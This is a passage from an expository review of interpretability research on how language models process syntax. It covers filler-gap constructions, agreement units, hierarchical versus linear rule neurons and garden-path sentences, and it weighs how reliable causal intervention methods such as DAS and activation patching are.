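In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", although English objects normally follow the verb. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. "I know that the man liked" has no filler, so it still needs an object after "liked". A model that connects the filler to its gap should therefore assign a higher probability to a period after the first string and to a word like "him" after the second.

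Many constructions have this relation, including "Who did the man like?" and "It was the boy that the man liked". Linguists largely agree that these constructions share some structure, even though they look different. A model that had only memorized word patterns might handle each construction separately.

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested this on seven constructions in Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), the trained method that Yao and colleagues later used to find the number direction. DAS looks for a direction $a$ of length 1 such that swapping a vector's value along $a$ changes the prediction. If $b$ is the vector from the base sentence and $s$ the one from the source sentence, the new vector is

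$$b' = b + (s\cdot a - b\cdot a)\,a.$$

For example, if $a = (1,0)$, $b = (2,5)$ and $s = (-3,1)$, the result is $(-3,5)$. The first entry comes from the source $s$, and the second stays as it was in $b$. Training changes only $a$, not the language model. It might train $a$ to make the model predict a period after "I know that the man liked", as if the sentence contained "who". Boguraev and colleagues then tested the same direction on a construction it had not been trained on, such as "It was clear that the man liked".

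The directions transferred to new constructions much more strongly than to two controls, one of which was subject–verb agreement over a similar distance. But transfer was weaker when the filler changed from a person to a thing, as from "who" to "what", even within the same construction. The usual grammatical account of fillers and gaps doesn't distinguish people from things, so this looks like a lexical influence on a structural mechanism. Boguraev and colleagues compare it to an effect in people, who reuse a recently heard sentence structure more readily when a word is repeated too. They also note that human grammar may be less rule-like than linguists have assumed, so imperfect transfer doesn't necessarily mean the model failed to learn the rule.

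Rare constructions also tended to gain more from directions trained on other constructions, which suggests that a model reuses a mechanism learned from common constructions to process rare ones. Relative clauses were one exception, because they are very common but their directions transferred poorly. Boguraev and colleagues attribute this to how little relative clauses resemble the rarer constructions, but they offered that explanation after seeing the result.

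Transfer between sentences with one and two clauses was also weak. In a sentence like "I know who the boy said that the man liked", a direction trained on single clauses worked until the first verb, then mostly stopped working, and recovered somewhat at the second verb. The early success isn't surprising, because a left-to-right model has no information to distinguish the two kinds of sentence before the first verb. The drop suggests that the model represents a filler differently when another clause comes between it and its gap. A model with a single rule for fillers and gaps would probably show more transfer.

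### Heads that several constructions share

Similar vectors can come from different components, so shared directions don't prove a shared circuit. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) tested for one by patching individual attention heads, mostly in Pythia-1B. In all seven filler-gap constructions, the same three heads (heads 5 and 6 in layer 7 and head 2 in layer 9) contributed most to carrying information from the filler to the verb. The same pattern appeared in 20 natural sentences but not in a control task that required a fact about the world ("Paris is the capital of"). In larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models, the constructions also shared heads.

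The training history supports this. Embedded questions like "I know who the man liked" are about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts like "Who the man liked was me". The mechanism was close to its final strength by step 4,000 for embedded questions but still short of it at step 10,000 for pseudo-clefts. Both constructions ended up using the same attention heads, which there would be little reason to expect if the model had learned a separate word pattern for each.

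Kumon and Yanaka found no such common mechanism for negative polarity items, which are words like "any" and "ever". These words need a suitable context, such as a negation ("No student liked any"), a condition ("if the guest eats any") or a question. The researchers compared eight contexts, and the heads and layers that mattered differed from one to the next. They suggest this is because these words depend on meaning as well as syntax. Graichen and colleagues' review found that models do worse on most contrasts where syntax and meaning interact, and the lack of a shared mechanism may be one reason.

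To test whether the three heads matter outside their own test sentences, Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' activations by up to 1.5 and ran BLiMP again. Accuracy rose on nearly all the filler-gap contrasts, or stayed the same where it was already at its limit, including on types of gap they had not used to find the heads. It also rose noticeably on several other kinds of contrast, including those with negative polarity items and center-embedded sentences. Accuracy on agreement rose only when a phrase or clause separates the noun from the verb. They conclude that the heads may have a more general role in capturing hierarchical dependencies.

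A more modest interpretation is that the heads carry information past intervening words, regardless of which rule selects the source word. That would help with any long dependency, including those in center-embedded sentences, so the improvements don't show which rule is used. A similar experiment with HANS in Gemma 3 1B raised accuracy from 52.3% to 54.9%, but guessing would score 50%, so the gain is weak evidence that the model stopped using the word-overlap shortcut.

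Head 6 in layer 7 appears in both studies of Pythia-1B. It is one of the three filler-gap heads, and at the end of training it was also the third most important head for agreement. Its agreement score was only 6.4%, though, compared with 67.1% for the leading head, which wasn't one of the three filler-gap heads. The heads used for the two kinds of dependency therefore overlap slightly in this model, but agreement relies mainly on a different head.

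### Units shared between kinds of agreement

Subject–verb agreement is only one kind of agreement. "This" has to match "chair" in "this chair", and "themselves" has to match an earlier noun. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for units (single entries in the residual stream) shared between these kinds in seven models, using all 67 of BLiMP's contrasts. For each contrast, they compared activations at the end of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and selected the 1% of units that differed most. Sets selected from two halves of the same contrast overlapped by 63% to 95%, while two random sets would overlap by about 1%. The table shows the overlap between different contrasts.

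| Contrasts compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Two within determiner–noun agreement ("this chair") | 69% |
| Two within subject–verb agreement | 40% |
| Two within pronoun agreement ("themselves") | 23% |
| Two different kinds of agreement | 15–23% |
| Agreement and any other grammatical contrast | 6–8% |

The different kinds of agreement have something in common, but it may not be purely grammatical. As a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. The units that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. That is slightly less than the overlap between kinds of agreement, but much more than the overlap between agreement and the rest of grammar. Some of the agreement units may therefore respond to any odd choice of word, whether the problem is grammar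 or meaning.

No unit was in the top 1% for all 67 contrasts, although one in Gemma was in the top 1% for 52. Kryvosheieva and colleagues take this as evidence against units that process syntax in general, but the method would probably miss such units. If a model parses "The keys are here" and "The keys is here" in the same way and only then detects the wrong verb, the units that do the parsing will be about equally active in both sentences, so the comparison will not select them.

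Disabling the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 points for random units. The effect ranged from 20.9 points in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek's model, so in some models these units may mostly indicate that the model has detected an error. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe their analyses as primarily correlational.

The overlap extends partly across languages. In Gemma, the units for agreement overlapped by 10% between English and Russian and by 2% between English and Chinese. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax shared more units for subject–verb agreement. Yao and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that a head in another Gemma model carries the subject's number in both English and Spanish. A head that works in two languages can't depend on particular English word pairs, but it could still depend on position, because both languages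 usually put the subject before the verb.

### Separate components for hierarchical and linear rules

If models use both structure and shortcuts, researchers might find separate components for each. Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) report what sounds like such a separation in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*. They showed six models, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, ten sentences labeled as following or breaking an unstated rule, then asked whether a new sentence followed it. Some rules came from ordinary English, Italian or Japanese grammar, and others depended only on word position.

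| Rule | Follows the rule | Breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statement | a woman reads a chapter | a woman reads chapter a |
| "Doesn't" as the fifth word | a woman reads a doesn't chapter | a woman reads a chapter doesn't |
| Statement in reverse | chapter a reads woman a | chapter a reads a woman |

For each rule, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues estimated which 1% of neurons had the largest effect on the answer. These sets overlapped much more between two hierarchical rules than between a hierarchical rule and a linear one. Disabling the neurons for one type of rule mainly hurt accuracy on that type. The separation was clear in four of the six models but missing in the smallest one and in Llama 2, and it was inconsistent in Japanese. The researchers suggest that specialization grows with scale, though Llama 2 is as large as Mistral, which did show the separation.

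The researchers replaced every real word with an invented one and repeated the tests, to check whether the neurons simply distinguished normal English from strange English. The models did little better than chance, but the same neurons still mattered, and those for hierarchical rules still mainly affected the hierarchical tests.

This rules out an explanation based on familiar words, but not one based on local word order. The examples that broke a hierarchical rule always had their last two words swapped. To reject "a woman reads chapter a", a model only has to detect the "a" at the end. With invented words, it could learn from the ten examples which word shouldn't come last. So the "hierarchical" neurons may not compute any hierarchy.

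The linear rules also differ from the shortcuts that matter in this debate. Agreeing with the nearest noun often helps a model predict ordinary text, whereas putting "doesn't" in fifth place does not. The closest case in the study was an Italian rule that made the first noun's article agree in gender with the *last* noun. Finding separate neurons for such rules doesn't show that a model has a removable component for agreement attraction. Ahuja and colleagues' two subnetworks are closer to what the mixed view predicts, because both apply to the same task, but they come from small models trained on artificial sentences.

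The most direct evidence for the mixed view in models trained on natural text comes from garden-path sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", where "the deer" at first looks like the object of "hunted". In 2024 Michael Hanna and Aaron Mueller used sparse autoencoders to find the features that determine how a model continues such a sentence at the ambiguous point. Many of these features related to syntactic structure, but some reflected heuristics with no syntactic relevance. Most active features favored one reading and some favored the other, so the model seemed to give weight to both at once.

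In this case the structural and heuristic features contributed to the same prediction, as expected under the mixed view. Hanna and Mueller also found that the models did not reuse these features when later answering questions about the sentences. A wrong answer to "Did the man hunt the deer?" is therefore uncertain evidence about how the model initially processed the sentence.

### How reliable the methods are

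A trained intervention, like a flexible probe, can fail by learning something about the training sentences that the model doesn't use. To check for this, Kumon and Yanaka trained DAS on one set of sentences and tested it on another with new words and a new template. Its measured effects fell sharply on the new sentences, while the results of activation patching, which involves no training, stayed the same. DAS also underestimated the role of attention in the early and middle layers, even on familiar kinds of sentence, so someone using it alone would have placed the filler-gap mechanism too late in the network.

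Boguraev and colleagues' main conclusion, that filler-gap constructions share a mechanism, holds up well because patching finds shared heads without any training. Their finding that transfer weakens when "who" changes to "what" is less certain. A DAS direction trained on sentences about people may have learned something specific to people, in which case the weaker transfer would be due to DAS and not to the model. Patching the three shared heads between "who" and "what" sentences would help settle which is responsible.

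Yao and colleagues also relied on DAS for their claim that number travels along a single direction, and they trained and tested it on the same 16 subject nouns. This is less worrying because they applied DAS to individual heads, where Kumon and Yanaka found it agreed better with patching, and because the rest of the circuit doesn't depend on that direction. The full circuit was 82% sufficient with 13 new subject nouns and 85% sufficient with 36 new verbs.

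To select the circuit's 18 neurons, Yao and colleagues ranked neurons with an approximate gradient-based method, added a few by hand, and removed three that made little difference. They acknowledge that each stage involved judgment. They then tested the selection by leaving the circuit intact and replacing the activations of all the other neurons in the same layers and positions with those from random sentences. The agreement gap barely changed, going from 3.48 to about 3.5 when the other sentence had a subject of the opposite number. So the 18 neurons aren't an arbitrary sample of a much larger group with the same function.

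That check covers only the layers and positions the researchers chose to examine. A computation that finds the subject could be spread over many heads in earlier layers, and a search that ranks components one at a time might miss it, as happened with networks that match brackets without any stack-like attention. This may partly explain why the best-understood part of the agreement circuit is the part that moves grammatical number, which one head can do nearly alone.

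A circuit found in one model may not exist in another, or even in the same model later in training. The loss of one of the ten Pythia-410M models spiked partway through training. Before the spike, 12 neurons at the subject were enough to reach 50% necessity and sufficiency. At the end of training it took 30, and none of the original 12 was among them, yet the model's accuracy on agreement had not fallen. The procedure may carry over between models even if the components do not. A 2024 study that Yao and colleagues cite traced circuits for four tasks across Pythia models and found that the algorithm stayed the same during training while the components implementing it changed.
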